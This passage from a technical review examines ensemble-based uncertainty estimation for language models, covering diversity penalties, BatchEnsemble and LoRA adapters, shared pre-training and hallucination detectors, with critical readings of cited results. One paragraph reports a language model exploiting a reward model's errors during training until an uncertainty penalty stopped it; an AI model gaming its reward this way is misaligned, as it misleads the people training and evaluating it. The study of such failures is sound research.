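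They stack the $A$ matrices of all members on top of each other. Five rank-8 adapters give a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ with 40 rows. If all members have the same $A$, only 8 of these rows are independent, so the rank of $\mathbf{A}$ indicates how much the members differ. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm $\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values. Dividing it by the Frobenius norm $\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, prevents the optimizer from increasing the term by simply making the weights larger. For a question with a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$, the loss is

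$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\bar r(y^w) - \bar r(y^l)\bigr) - \lambda\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_*}{\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert_F}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the members' average score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the second term is averaged over the adapted matrices. (The paper prints both terms with a plus sign, which gives a quantity to maximize.)

For two rank-1 adapters with rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 if both rows are $(1, 0)$, 1.34 if the second row is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, and at its maximum of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ if the second row is $(0, 1)$. Random rows with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so for five rank-8 adapters with 4096 columns, random starting values already put the ratio within about 0.1% of its maximum of $\sqrt{40}$. The term can therefore do little more than stop adapters from becoming similar during training. It also doesn't depend on the $B$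 matrices or the members' scores, so it rewards diversity in weights even if the members' predictions are similar.

The measured benefit was small. With Llama2-7B, an ordinary LoRA ensemble of five members predicted people's preferences correctly 71.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the diverse ensemble. Calibration error fell from 0.496 to 0.485, which is still very high. With a much smaller model, accuracy didn't change and calibration error rose by 0.001.

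The stronger evidence comes from text that a language model produced while training against the ensemble. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first, which made it hard to tell good text from text that exploited the reward model's errors. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually as the text moved further from the original model's output. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted this uncertainty from the reward, the language model no longer exploited those errors, though they warn that the penalty can also discourage good but unusual answers. Calculating the singular values lengthens training.

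### Rewarding different predictions

Negative correlation learning, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues credit to Liu and Yao (1999), rewards differences in the predictions themselves. For a numerical target $y$, a simple form gives member $m$, with prediction $f_m$, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_m = (f_m - y)^2 - \lambda\,(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the members' average prediction. When $\lambda = 1$, the average of these losses over all members is exactly $(\bar f - y)^2$, so only the ensemble's error counts. If the right value is 10, two members that predict 4 and 16 have the same loss as two that both predict 10. The first pair disagrees strongly, but only because each member is wrong in a way that the other cancels.

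For probabilities, the equivalent is the members' average loss minus $\lambda$ times the geometric spread. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the loss of the geometric pool. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this idea on language models that predict text one byte at a time and have 2.8 to 51 million parameters. They trained a parent model, split off a branch after 62.5% of training, and let both continue on the same remaining data in different orders. The parent trained normally, while the branch minimized

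$$\mathcal{J}_\lambda = L(q_B) - 2\lambda\rho,\qquad \rho = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_P(y)\,q_B(y)}\Bigr]$$

Here $q_P$ and $q_B$ are the parent's and branch's predictions, $L(q_B)$ is the branch's ordinary loss, and $\rho$ is the geometric spread of the pair. The factor of 2 makes the branch minimize the pair's pooled loss when $\lambda = 1$.

They first tried several values of $\lambda$ on the smallest model. All figures are in bits per byte:

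| Pair | Members' average loss | Geometric spread | Loss of geometric pool | Loss of arithmetic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 | 1.5348 |
| $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 | 1.5345 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 | 1.5341 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 | 1.5360 |
| Two models trained separately from the start | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 | 1.5142 |

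At $\lambda = 1$ the spread almost tripled, but the members' average loss rose by 0.012. Because the parent trained normally, nearly all of that increase came from the branch, whose loss rose by about 0.025.

The pattern was similar at all four model sizes tested with $\lambda = 1$. Spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its original value, but the members' average loss also rose, offsetting 93% to 106% of the added spread. The geometric pool improved slightly at three sizes and got worse at one. The arithmetic pool, which most ensembles use, got worse at all four. Each size had only one pair, and the changes in geometric-pool loss were small enough for variation between training runs to matter. The two separately trained models disagreed more than any rewarded pair and were individually as good as the unrewarded members, so members can disagree strongly without being individually worse.

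### Disagreement from worse members

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that this kind of penalty is pointless, which follows if the aim is a better pooled prediction. A detector could still benefit if the penalty increased disagreement mainly on wrong answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

Suppose one member answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a second member answers the same questions as a check. The second disagrees with 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones, so 75% of the disagreements are on wrong answers. If the second member is then damaged so that it gives a random, different answer to a quarter of the questions on which the two agreed, it disagrees with 14 wrong answers and 23 right ones. The number of disagreements more than doubles, but only 38% are on wrong answers, and the AUROC for detecting errors from disagreement falls from 0.78 to 0.71.

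A higher diversity score doesn't show that a training method has improved a detector. Researchers also need to compare how much the members disagree on right and wrong answers, and check how accurate each member remains. The correlation between variance and error that Menet and colleagues measured is closer to this test than their Jensen-Shannon divergence, because random damage to the members could also raise the divergence.

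### Decorrelating adapters inside one model

Diversity can also make one model hallucinate less. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) run each input through several parallel streams of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Each stream has its own adapters and learned prefix, and the system combines the streams' final internal states into a single prediction.

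The reasoning comes from the mathematics of averaging noisy signals. If $P$ streams have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$ (here a correlation, not the spread), their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac{1-\rho}{P} + \rho\Bigr)$$

Four uncorrelated streams cut the variance to a quarter. With a correlation of 0.5, four streams cut it only to 62.5%, and no number of streams can bring it below 50%.

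To reduce correlation, they add a term adapted from Barlow Twins, a method for training image models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i<j}\,\lVert C^{(ij)} - I\rVert_F$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, and $C^{(ij)}$ contains the correlations between the standardized internal features of streams $i$ and $j$. The term pushes correlations between different features towards 0 and correlations between matching features towards 1. At its minimum, the two streams would have identical standardized features, the opposite of decorrelation. The printed loss therefore doesn't explain why the streams became less similar in the experiments.

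The similarity index is based on the cosine between the streams' internal states, and a value of 1 means that the streams are identical. The table shows the results with four streams. The gain is the average relative improvement in score on six hallucination tests.

| What each stream has of its own | Barlow Twins term | Similarity index | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | No | 0.999 | 0.5% |
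| Prefix only | Yes | 0.999 | 1.4% |
| Prefix and adapters throughout the model | No | 0.354 | 2.9% |
| Prefix and adapters throughout the model | Yes | 0.153 | 4.9% |
| Prefix and adapters in attention layers only | Yes | 0.411 | 12.8% |

The least similar streams didn't give the best results. Restricting the adapters and the added term to the attention layers made the streams more alike but more than doubled the gain. The best number of streams varied by task. On three tests of factual recall, a single stream did best, as one would expect if extra streams add no knowledge. Gains were about twice as large on tests of faithfulness as on tests of factual accuracy.

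Chakrabarti and Balachundhar's largest gain was an increase in a test score from 0.400 to 0.502. They describe it as a 25.6% reduction in hallucinations, but that figure is the relative increase in the score. The error rate fell from 60% to about 50%, a reduction of 17%. The test was the summarization part of HaluEval, in which the standard task is to judge whether a text contains a hallucination. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so even the improved model was close to chance.

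They also copied internal states at random from one stream to another, which made the streams more similar and lowered scores by 0.003 to 0.007. They regard this as causal evidence that diversity helps, but copying states can also disrupt the model's calculations, which may explain the drop instead. All the experiments used one model with half a billion parameters.

This method is designed to prevent hallucinations rather than detect them. It merges the streams before the output layer, which leaves no separate predictions to compare, so it can't flag any hallucinations that remain.

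## How much disagreement survives when weights are shared

Members that share weights can differ only through the small parts they don't share. Researchers measure how much disagreement remains by comparing such an ensemble with one that shares less, and the result depends heavily on which ensemble they choose for the comparison. BatchEnsemble members have disagreed far less than separately trained image classifiers, and LoRA adapters far less than separately trained language models. But in one study, adapters gave different answers more often than fully fine-tuned copies of the same model.

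### BatchEnsemble members that act like one network

Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes through the training data. Both ensembles had four members, dropout used four runs, and they repeated everything with five random seeds. They tested the classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, heavily corrupted versions of them, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that fit none of the CIFAR-10 labels.

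| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos: accuracy (%) | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary photos: calibration error (%) | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary photos: mutual information | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted photos: calibration error (%) | 32.3 | 25.1 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| Corrupted photos: mutual information | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
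| House numbers: AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| House numbers: mutual information | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was hardly better than a single network on any of these measures, and its mutual information was about one-twentieth of the deep ensemble's. Its members became less certain on unfamiliar images but still disagreed little. Predictive entropy rose from 0.088 on ordinary photographs to 0.495 on house numbers, and disagreement between members accounted for only about 2% of it in both cases. In the deep ensemble, disagreement accounted for 27% of predictive entropy on ordinary photographs and 33% on house numbers.

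A detector based on mutual information can still work when the values are low, since dividing every score by 20 would leave AUROC unchanged. BatchEnsemble's mutual information was still five times higher on house numbers than on ordinary photographs. But the AUROC figures in the table are computed from the confidence of the averaged prediction, so they don't measure how well the members' disagreement separates the two sets.

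Zamyatin and colleagues trained small digit classifiers and found that BatchEnsemble members almost never chose different top answers, even on corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. The members' weights had a cosine similarity close to 1. Members of the deep ensemble had quite different weights and disagreed much more.

### What the scaling vectors can reach

One explanation is that BatchEnsemble can't represent most combinations of members. Take the weight matrices of two members and divide one by the other, entry by entry. The shared entry $W_{jl}$ cancels:

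$$\frac{(W_1)_{jl}}{(W_2)_{jl}} = \frac{r_{1,j}}{r_{2,j}}\cdot\frac{s_{1,l}}{s_{2,l}}$$

The quotients therefore form an outer product of two vectors, which has rank 1: every row is a multiple of every other row. Two separately trained matrices have no such restriction. For example, let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

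The rows of quotients are $(1,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 0.5)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so no shared matrix and scaling vectors can produce this pair. If you drew the entries of both matrices independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that BatchEnsemble could represent the pair would be zero. Zamyatin and colleagues express this by saying that the reachable sets of weights have measure zero.

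This restriction on the weights doesn't determine how much predictions can differ. LoRA ensembles have a similar restriction. The matrices of two members with rank-8 adapters differ by a matrix of rank at most 16, so almost all pairs of 4096 by 4096 matrices are out of their reach too. Even a tiny set of reachable weights can contain members that disagree completely. Suppose one member's last layer gives two answers the scores 2 and −2, so the first answer has a probability of 98%. A second member whose $r$ is $(-1,\ -1)$ instead of $(1,\ 1)$ gives them the scores −2 and 2, so the second answer has a probability of 98%.

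*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a more realistic example. Kirsch took one trained digit classifier and learned ten sets of masks for it. Each mask keeps some rows or columns of a weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so it is a scaling vector of zeros and ones. The ten sub-networks therefore fit BatchEnsemble's formula, with a frozen shared matrix. The training objective rewarded differences between the masks, and the sub-networks ended up with nearly as much mutual information as separately trained networks of the same width. This shows that scaling vectors can produce substantial disagreement, at least when they are trained to differ.

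### Where ordinary training takes the members

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce much disagreement because the members' own changes are small compared with the shared weights, and the shared gradient overwhelms them. Most of what the ensemble learns would then go into the shared weights. This is one plausible interpretation of the results, not a finding from a separate experiment.

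The starting values give some support to it. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of the scaling vectors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Two members that start this way have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{(1 + 0.5^2)^2} = 0.64$$

If the digit networks started there and finished close to 1, training must have brought their weights together.

Wen and colleagues used random signs, which would have started the members much further apart. They also split each training batch among the members, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues gave all members every example. Either difference could affect diversity, but no one has tested them separately. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict with the 2020 results to scale, because the earlier networks were larger and trained for longer. They say larger models, longer training and transformers (the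 attention-based design behind almost all current language models) still need to be tested.

Giving members more weights of their own only partly restored disagreement. In a variant of BatchEnsemble, Zamyatin and colleagues rescaled the entries inside each small image filter instead of whole channels. For a filter with nine weights, each member has six numbers of its own, which removes most of the memory saving. Disagreement on images of house numbers, measured by mutual information, rose from 0.010 to 0.043, less than a sixth of the deep ensemble's, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.8% to 93.1%.

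BatchEnsemble has done better on tabular and time-series data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, ten members roughly matched ten separate networks in both accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units for the tabular data. The paper suggests that BatchEnsemble members have difficulty diverging in image networks because these reuse each filter across the whole picture. It notes that this can't explain the digit result, because the digit networks had no such filters.

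The members of a BatchEnsemble and those of a deep ensemble sometimes showed different amounts of disagreement even when the two methods' overall scores matched. In a test on California house prices that included districts with more extreme values than any in the training data, the variance between members' predictions rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. On two of the classification tests, though, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than the deep ensemble's members did.

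The results on transformers are less encouraging. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) applied BatchEnsemble with 16 members to a pre-trained vision transformer. The ensemble classified 68.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a single fine-tuned network. This shows that BatchEnsemble can be hard to adapt to a pre-trained transformer, but accuracy is little evidence of how much the members disagree.

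Arteaga and colleagues' Mistral-7B ensemble starts with even less variety than the image classifiers, since its members' weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.999. Fine-tuning would have to make the members more different, whereas training seems to have made the digit classifiers more alike. The ensemble's epistemic measurements lack diversity, which is consistent with the concern that fine-tuning may not make the members differ enough.

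### Language models that separate late in training

Fine-tuned models in an ensemble share all of their pre-training, including the random starting weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much such a shared history reduces disagreement, using byte-level models like those in their diversity-reward experiment. In this setup, which they call late branching, a parent and a branch again shared the first part of training, but the researchers tested several branching points and gave neither model a reward. All the weights in both models remained trainable.

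The main fits used five sizes, from about 2.7 to 170 million parameters. Each model trained on 200 bytes of text per parameter, and the pairs separated after 1, 5, 25 or 125 of those bytes. For comparison, the researchers trained another model of each size separately, with different starting weights and a different data order. The retained share $R$ is the geometric spread of the branched pair divided by the spread of the separately trained pair. If a pair separates after $b$ bytes per parameter out of a total of $T$, the share of spread lost is approximately

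$$1 - R = 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

| Shared part of training | Spread lost, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% |

The exponent is below one, so the first part of shared training reduces the spread most, with the first eighth removing about a third of it. The correlation between the measured pairs' weights was 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branch and 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest.

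The formula can't predict the diversity of a fine-tuned ensemble. The latest branch came after 62.5% of training, so the 90% figure is an extrapolation. At 100% the formula gives an 86% loss of diversity, but the true loss is 100% because two models that never separate are identical. Fine-tuning a large language model usually adds only a tiny fraction to its total training, so it falls in the range where the formula breaks down. Fine-tuning also moves to new data and a new task, while these branches continued on the text they would have seen anyway. The experiment had only one parent and one separately trained comparison at each size.

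The starting weights mattered much more than the data order in these experiments. Separately trained pairs that differed in both had only about 4% more spread than pairs that differed in starting weights alone. Fine-tuned members largely lack variety in starting weights, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that data order contributed more in adapter ensembles.

### Adapters compared with full training

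Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze the parents after 125 bytes per parameter and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining text. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs in which all weights could change. The table gives the spread as a percentage of the spread between two separately trained models.

| Model width | All weights trained after the split | Rank-8 adapters | Adapters with rank half the width |
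|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 24.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 256 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 384 | 30.7 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| 512 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 768 | 38.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 |

The branches with all weights free kept a larger share of the disagreement in wider models, so shared training may reduce disagreement less in large models. Rank-8 adapters showed no such trend. Some of the gap between the two may come from differences in training other than the number of free weights, because the full branches kept their optimizer state while the adapters started with a new optimizer and a different learning rate.

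The adapters disagreed less, but they were also worse at predicting text. At every size and rank, a pooled pair of adapters had a higher loss than a single model with all its weights trained on the remaining text.

Mühlematter and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion for image classifiers. They fine-tuned 16 adapters on a frozen vision transformer and compared them with 16 fully fine-tuned copies, all starting from the same pre-trained weights. On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, the adapter members disagreed on the top answer more often than the full copies did. The full copies stayed close to the pre-trained weights, while each adapter added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to those of the other adapters.

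Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that their comparison used separately pre-trained models, while this one used copies of a single pre-trained model. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because they also compared adapters with full training from a shared parent and still found less spread among the adapters.

The choice of measure explains some of the conflict. Mühlematter and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood of single networks and of ensembles. If a single network is typical of the members, the difference is the arithmetic spread. The table gives this difference for four of their tests, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

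| Test | Training | One network | Ensemble | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Full | 1.181 | 0.745 | 0.436 |
| | Adapters | 0.671 | 0.587 | 0.084 |
| Skin lesions | Full | 1.138 | 0.536 | 0.602 |
| | Adapters | 0.569 | 0.342 | 0.227 |
| Film reviews | Full | 0.345 | 0.234 | 0.111 |
| | Adapters | 0.292 | 0.208 | 0.084 |
| Sound clips | Full | 0.410 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| | Adapters | 0.461 | 0.328 | 0.133 |

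Adapters had less spread than full copies on three of the four tests, including the skin lesions, even though they disagreed on the top answer more often there. The full copies' overconfidence probably explains this. On the skin lesions, a fully fine-tuned network had a calibration error of 13.9%, compared with 8.5% for a network with one adapter. When confident members disagree, at least one of them has a large loss, so a few disagreements can produce a large spread. The adapters disagreed more often, but each disagreement added less to the spread.

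The adapter members' disagreements still seem to have been useful. Ensembling raised accuracy on the skin lesion task from 83.2% to 88.0% with adapters, but only from 84.1% to 85.8% with full copies of the model. On CIFAR-100, the two gains were almost equal.

Much of the method's other success came from the adapters themselves and didn't require an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a single network with an adapter had a calibration error of 1.4%. Combining 16 of them raised the error to 3.5% because the average was underconfident. When the researchers used confidence to tell CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.859 for a single adapter, 0.899 for the adapter ensemble, and 0.748 for the ensemble of full copies.

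Only the film-review test involved language. In it, BERT, a much smaller and older language model, classified sentences as positive or negative. The eight full copies were slightly more accurate (93.2% compared with 92.7%), but the eight adapters were slightly better calibrated. The analysis of how often members disagreed covered only the skin lesions.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensemble members built from one pre-trained model, whether adapters or full copies, are likely to inherit its factual errors and agree on them. Comparing the two does not measure this problem, which is the larger one for hallucination detection.

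Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate how much of a model's error can show up as disagreement by comparing the visible part (the spread) with the invisible part (the pool's reducible loss). Their figures for the byte model of width 192 allow a rough calculation. The members' average loss was 1.542 bits per byte and the irreducible loss is about 0.59 to 0.64, so a better model could remove 0.90 to 0.95 bits. The spread between two separately trained models, corrected for ensemble size, was 0.061 bits, so only 6% to 7% of the reducible error was visible as disagreement. For a pair of adapters of the same width, which had about a tenth of that spread, the share would be less than 1%.

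The visible share appears to grow with model size because the invisible part shrinks faster than the visible part. In the fits for pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which have similar sizes but belong to different generations, the spread falls in proportion to $N^{-0.118}$ and the invisible part to $N^{-0.276}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would have 24% less spread and 47% less invisible error. If the visible share started at 10%, it would rise to about 14%.

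This trend appeared in all six series of models that the researchers fitted, but its size is uncertain, and with some estimates of the irreducible loss, the increase is small. More importantly, these models were trained separately. Ensembles that save compute by sharing a pre-trained model might not follow the trend, since most of their members' errors were already in that model.

Disagreement can be useful even when it captures only a small part of the error, as long as it is larger where the error is larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by estimating the error on each text as the distance between the smaller models' predictions and those of a stronger reference model. For the larger public models, spread ranked the texts by this estimated error better than a single model's entropy did. This is encouraging for detection, but a text that is hard to predict is not the same as a false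 answer, and the reference model makes errors too.

### Why larger networks may disagree less

The fall in spread with model size fits an earlier finding by Kirsch, who called it "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and first showed it in ensembles of ensembles. Suppose that two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and a second pair makes the same two predictions. Each pair averages to (0.5, 0.5). If each pair counts as one member, the two members agree perfectly and the mutual information between them is zero. The networks within each pair still disagree strongly, but the ensemble no longer measures that disagreement.

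Larger groups of networks disagree less with each other, even if the individual networks vary at random, because the group averages all approach the same value. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and divided them into progressively larger sub-ensembles, starting with 24 groups of one and ending with two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell on photographs of house numbers, and so did its AUROC for detecting those photographs.

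Kirsch proposes that a wide network is in effect such a group, because its layers average over many units that could each have supported a prediction. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. The masking experiment, which recovered disagreement from one wide network, is also consistent with the idea. But the masks were trained to differ, so they may have created some of that disagreement, and Kirsch doesn't claim that the experiment proves the explanation. None of the tests used language models.

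The digit classifiers also show why the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to detection. As the networks got wider and agreed more, mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, but the AUROC for telling them apart improved slightly because the scores were better ordered.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that disagreement would also fall if larger models simply made smaller errors, which would make low disagreement in a large model partly a good sign. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that a threshold chosen for one model shouldn't be reused for a larger one.

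### Choosing a baseline for a fine-tuned language model

A single fine-tuned model is the baseline that takes the least compute, and comparing an ensemble with it shows whether the ensemble improves accuracy or calibration. Zamyatin and colleagues needed this comparison to conclude that BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network. But the comparison doesn't measure how much disagreement is lost when ensemble members share weights.

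Comparing adapters or scaling vectors with fully fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model, as in the work of Mühlematter and colleagues, shows what a team gives up by not training all the weights. If adapters disagree as usefully as full copies, a team that has already chosen a pre-trained model has little reason to store the copies. The comparison can't reveal errors that come from pre-training.

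Of these baselines, only separately pre-trained models can expose such errors, and even they will agree on a misconception that was common in all their training text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could use this baseline because their models were small. For large models, the nearest substitute is a pair of public models of similar size, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. These also differ in training data and ability, so some of their disagreement may arise only because one model is worse.

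None of these studies ran a direct test, which would fine-tune one large language model with scaling vectors, with separate adapters and with all weights free, then compare disagreement on right and wrong answers.

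## Using ensemble uncertainty to detect hallucinations

Disagreement between ensemble members can help detect hallucinations only if it is higher on false answers than on true ones. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) tested this on image captioning systems. The researchers trained five networks for each of four designs, and counted an object in a caption as hallucinated if it was not in the picture.

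Both parts of the ensemble's entropy correlated weakly with hallucination. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.36 for mutual information and 0.13 to 0.30 for mean member entropy. Mutual information had the higher correlation in all four designs.

Xiao and Wang also subtracted an uncertainty penalty from each candidate caption's score during decoding. In one design, a penalty on mutual information cut the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, while a penalty on mean member entropy cut it only to 4.1%. The entropy penalty also made 28.4% of the captions generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", compared with 4.6% under the mutual information penalty. These results suggest that disagreement between members is a better warning sign than their mean entropy, but they come from small, separately trained networks, which differ more than members built from one pre-trained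 model.

### A classifier that reads entropies

Arteaga and colleagues built a detector on their Mistral-7B BatchEnsemble, whose four members share all their weights except the scaling vectors. Instead of choosing an entropy threshold by hand, they trained a small classifier to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. The four members generate one answer together from their averaged probabilities.
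2. The system records the predictive entropy and the mean member entropy at every token.
3. It reduces the answer to four numbers: the value of each entropy at the first token, and the average of each over the whole answer.
4. The researchers label the answer as hallucinated or correct.
5. They train a classifier on 80% of 5,000 labelled answers and test it on the other 20%.

The false answer "Park Skaryszewski" and the supported answer "pattern recognition receptors" show why the first token has its own features. The first token's entropy is 2.02 bits in the false answer and 0.18 bits in the supported one, a much larger gap than the one between the answers' average entropies. The false answer was a response to the question of which park is close to Vistula street. The passage places Park Skaryszewski by the right bank of the Vistula river and doesn't mention a street of that name.

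On MMLU the answer is a single letter. If the model writes only that letter, the value at the first token equals the average, so the classifier receives only two different numbers.

Arteaga and colleagues compared their ensemble with a noisier version of itself, a LoRA ensemble, and a method that randomly samples several answers to the same question from one model. For each method, they tried five standard classifiers (k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine) and reported the highest accuracy.

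| Detection accuracy (%) | Faithfulness | Factual | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| BatchEnsemble with noise | 96.5 | 66.9 | 61.9 |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 92.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 |

With about 1,000 test answers, the standard error is roughly 0.5 percentage points for a score near 98% and 1.5 points for a score near 68%. BatchEnsemble's lead over the LoRA ensemble on faithfulness is therefore too large to be due to chance, and the LoRA ensemble's lead on factual hallucinations probably is too. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Picking the best of five classifiers by their test scores would also raise every figure slightly.

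Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the LoRA ensemble did best on factual hallucinations because strong weight decay on the $B$ matrices made its members vary more. They don't report how much the members disagreed, so readers can't check this explanation. Strong decay keeps every adapter small, which could just as easily make members more alike. The LoRA ensemble also answered fewer MMLU questions correctly, so its classifier had a different mix of right and wrong answers to classify.

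Training a classifier requires labelled answers. The training and test answers here came from the same kind of question, so the scores don't show how well a classifier trained on reading comprehension, for example, would detect hallucinations in medical advice.

### Whether disagreement contributes anything

The table doesn't isolate the contribution of disagreement, because it has no row for the entropy of a single fine-tuned model. If all four members made identical predictions, the predictive entropy would equal the mean member entropy at every token, but the classifier would still have the first-token value and the average, and it might still score highly.

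Arteaga and colleagues fine-tuned a single model but compared it with the ensemble only on how well it answered questions. The sampling method also uses one model, but it estimates uncertainty from repeated answers. The simplest baseline would estimate uncertainty directly from the model's probabilities.

This omission matters because BatchEnsemble members can be very similar. In the image classifiers that Zamyatin and colleagues trained, disagreement between members accounted for only about 2% of predictive entropy. If the share were as low in the Mistral-7B ensemble, the detector would have little more information than a single model could supply.

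Arteaga and colleagues also left mutual information out of the features, but the classifier can still recover it as the difference between the two averaged entropies they kept.

Logistic regression can compute this difference by giving the two averages equal weights with opposite signs, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can easily miss it. For example, three answers might have predictive entropy and mean member entropy of (1.00, 0.98), (1.00, 0.90) and (1.20, 1.18). The members disagree five times as much on the second answer as on the other two, with mutual information of 0.10 bits instead of 0.02. But the first answer is 0.08 away from the second and 0.28 away from the third, so the classifier would treat the first two as the most similar.

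Training the classifier on three different sets of inputs would separate these effects: the entropies of a single fine-tuned model, the ensemble's predictive entropy alone, and the ensemble's predictive entropy together with the mean entropy of its members. Any improvement of the third classifier over the second would have to come from comparing the members' predictions with their average.

### What "I don't know" does to the faithfulness test

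The 97.8% on faithfulness has another weakness. Arteaga and colleagues say in their appendix that they selected 5,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 validation set, all of them unanswerable. The only correct response to each was "I don't know", so a program that checked whether the model had written that phrase would score 100% without measuring any uncertainty.

The classifier's only inputs are entropies, but the phrase "I don't know" probably leaves a recognizable pattern in them. It was the target answer in about a third of the 40,000 fine-tuning examples, so the tokens after "I" should have almost no entropy in any ensemble member. If so, part of the 97.8% measures how well the classifier recognizes a stock phrase. This is an inference from the design of the test, since Arteaga and colleagues don't report the entropies of these answers.

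The test also contains no supported answers such as "pattern recognition receptors". Users can see when a model has replied "I don't know". They need help telling whether a definite answer comes from the passage, and this test doesn't measure whether the classifier can do that.

Arteaga and colleagues take the high accuracy as evidence that a model's internal states contain information about whether its output is hallucinated. That may well be true, but a stock phrase with a distinctive pattern of entropies would produce the same result. The factual test doesn't have this flaw, because right and wrong answers are both single letters. Scores on that test were between 67% and 74%.

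### The unclear out-of-distribution test

For the out-of-distribution test, Arteaga and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on answerable questions and evaluated them on unanswerable ones. A classifier needs examples of two classes, but this description doesn't make clear what the second class was. It could have been correct answers to unanswerable questions, or answers to answerable ones.

The second possibility is more likely. In an early attempt at the faithfulness test, they trained models only on answerable questions, and the models hallucinated on every test question. They later added unanswerable questions to the training data for this reason. A test of only unanswerable questions would therefore have given the classifier almost no correct answers to learn from.

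The size of the test set is consistent with this. One classifier's accuracy was 56.95%, which is impossible with 1,000 test answers, since 569.5 would have to be correct, but possible with 2,000. A test set of 2,000 would be a fifth of 10,000 answers, perhaps 5,000 from each kind of question. The experiment's code would show whether this is right.

If this reading is correct, the out-of-distribution test is closer to practical hallucination detection than the faithfulness test. The models nearly always gave a definite answer, and the classifier had to separate invented answers from answers to answerable questions, which would mostly be correct. BatchEnsemble's accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 50% for guessing if the two classes were equally large.

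The phrase "I don't know" may have made the faithfulness test easy, which would explain the fall from 97.8% to 62.4%. Alternatively, models trained on unanswerable questions may have learned to detect when a passage lacks the answer, which would make their entropies more informative even when they hallucinated. A faithfulness test that mixed supported answers with false ones and excluded every "I don't know" would distinguish the two explanations.

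### Letting each member write its own answer

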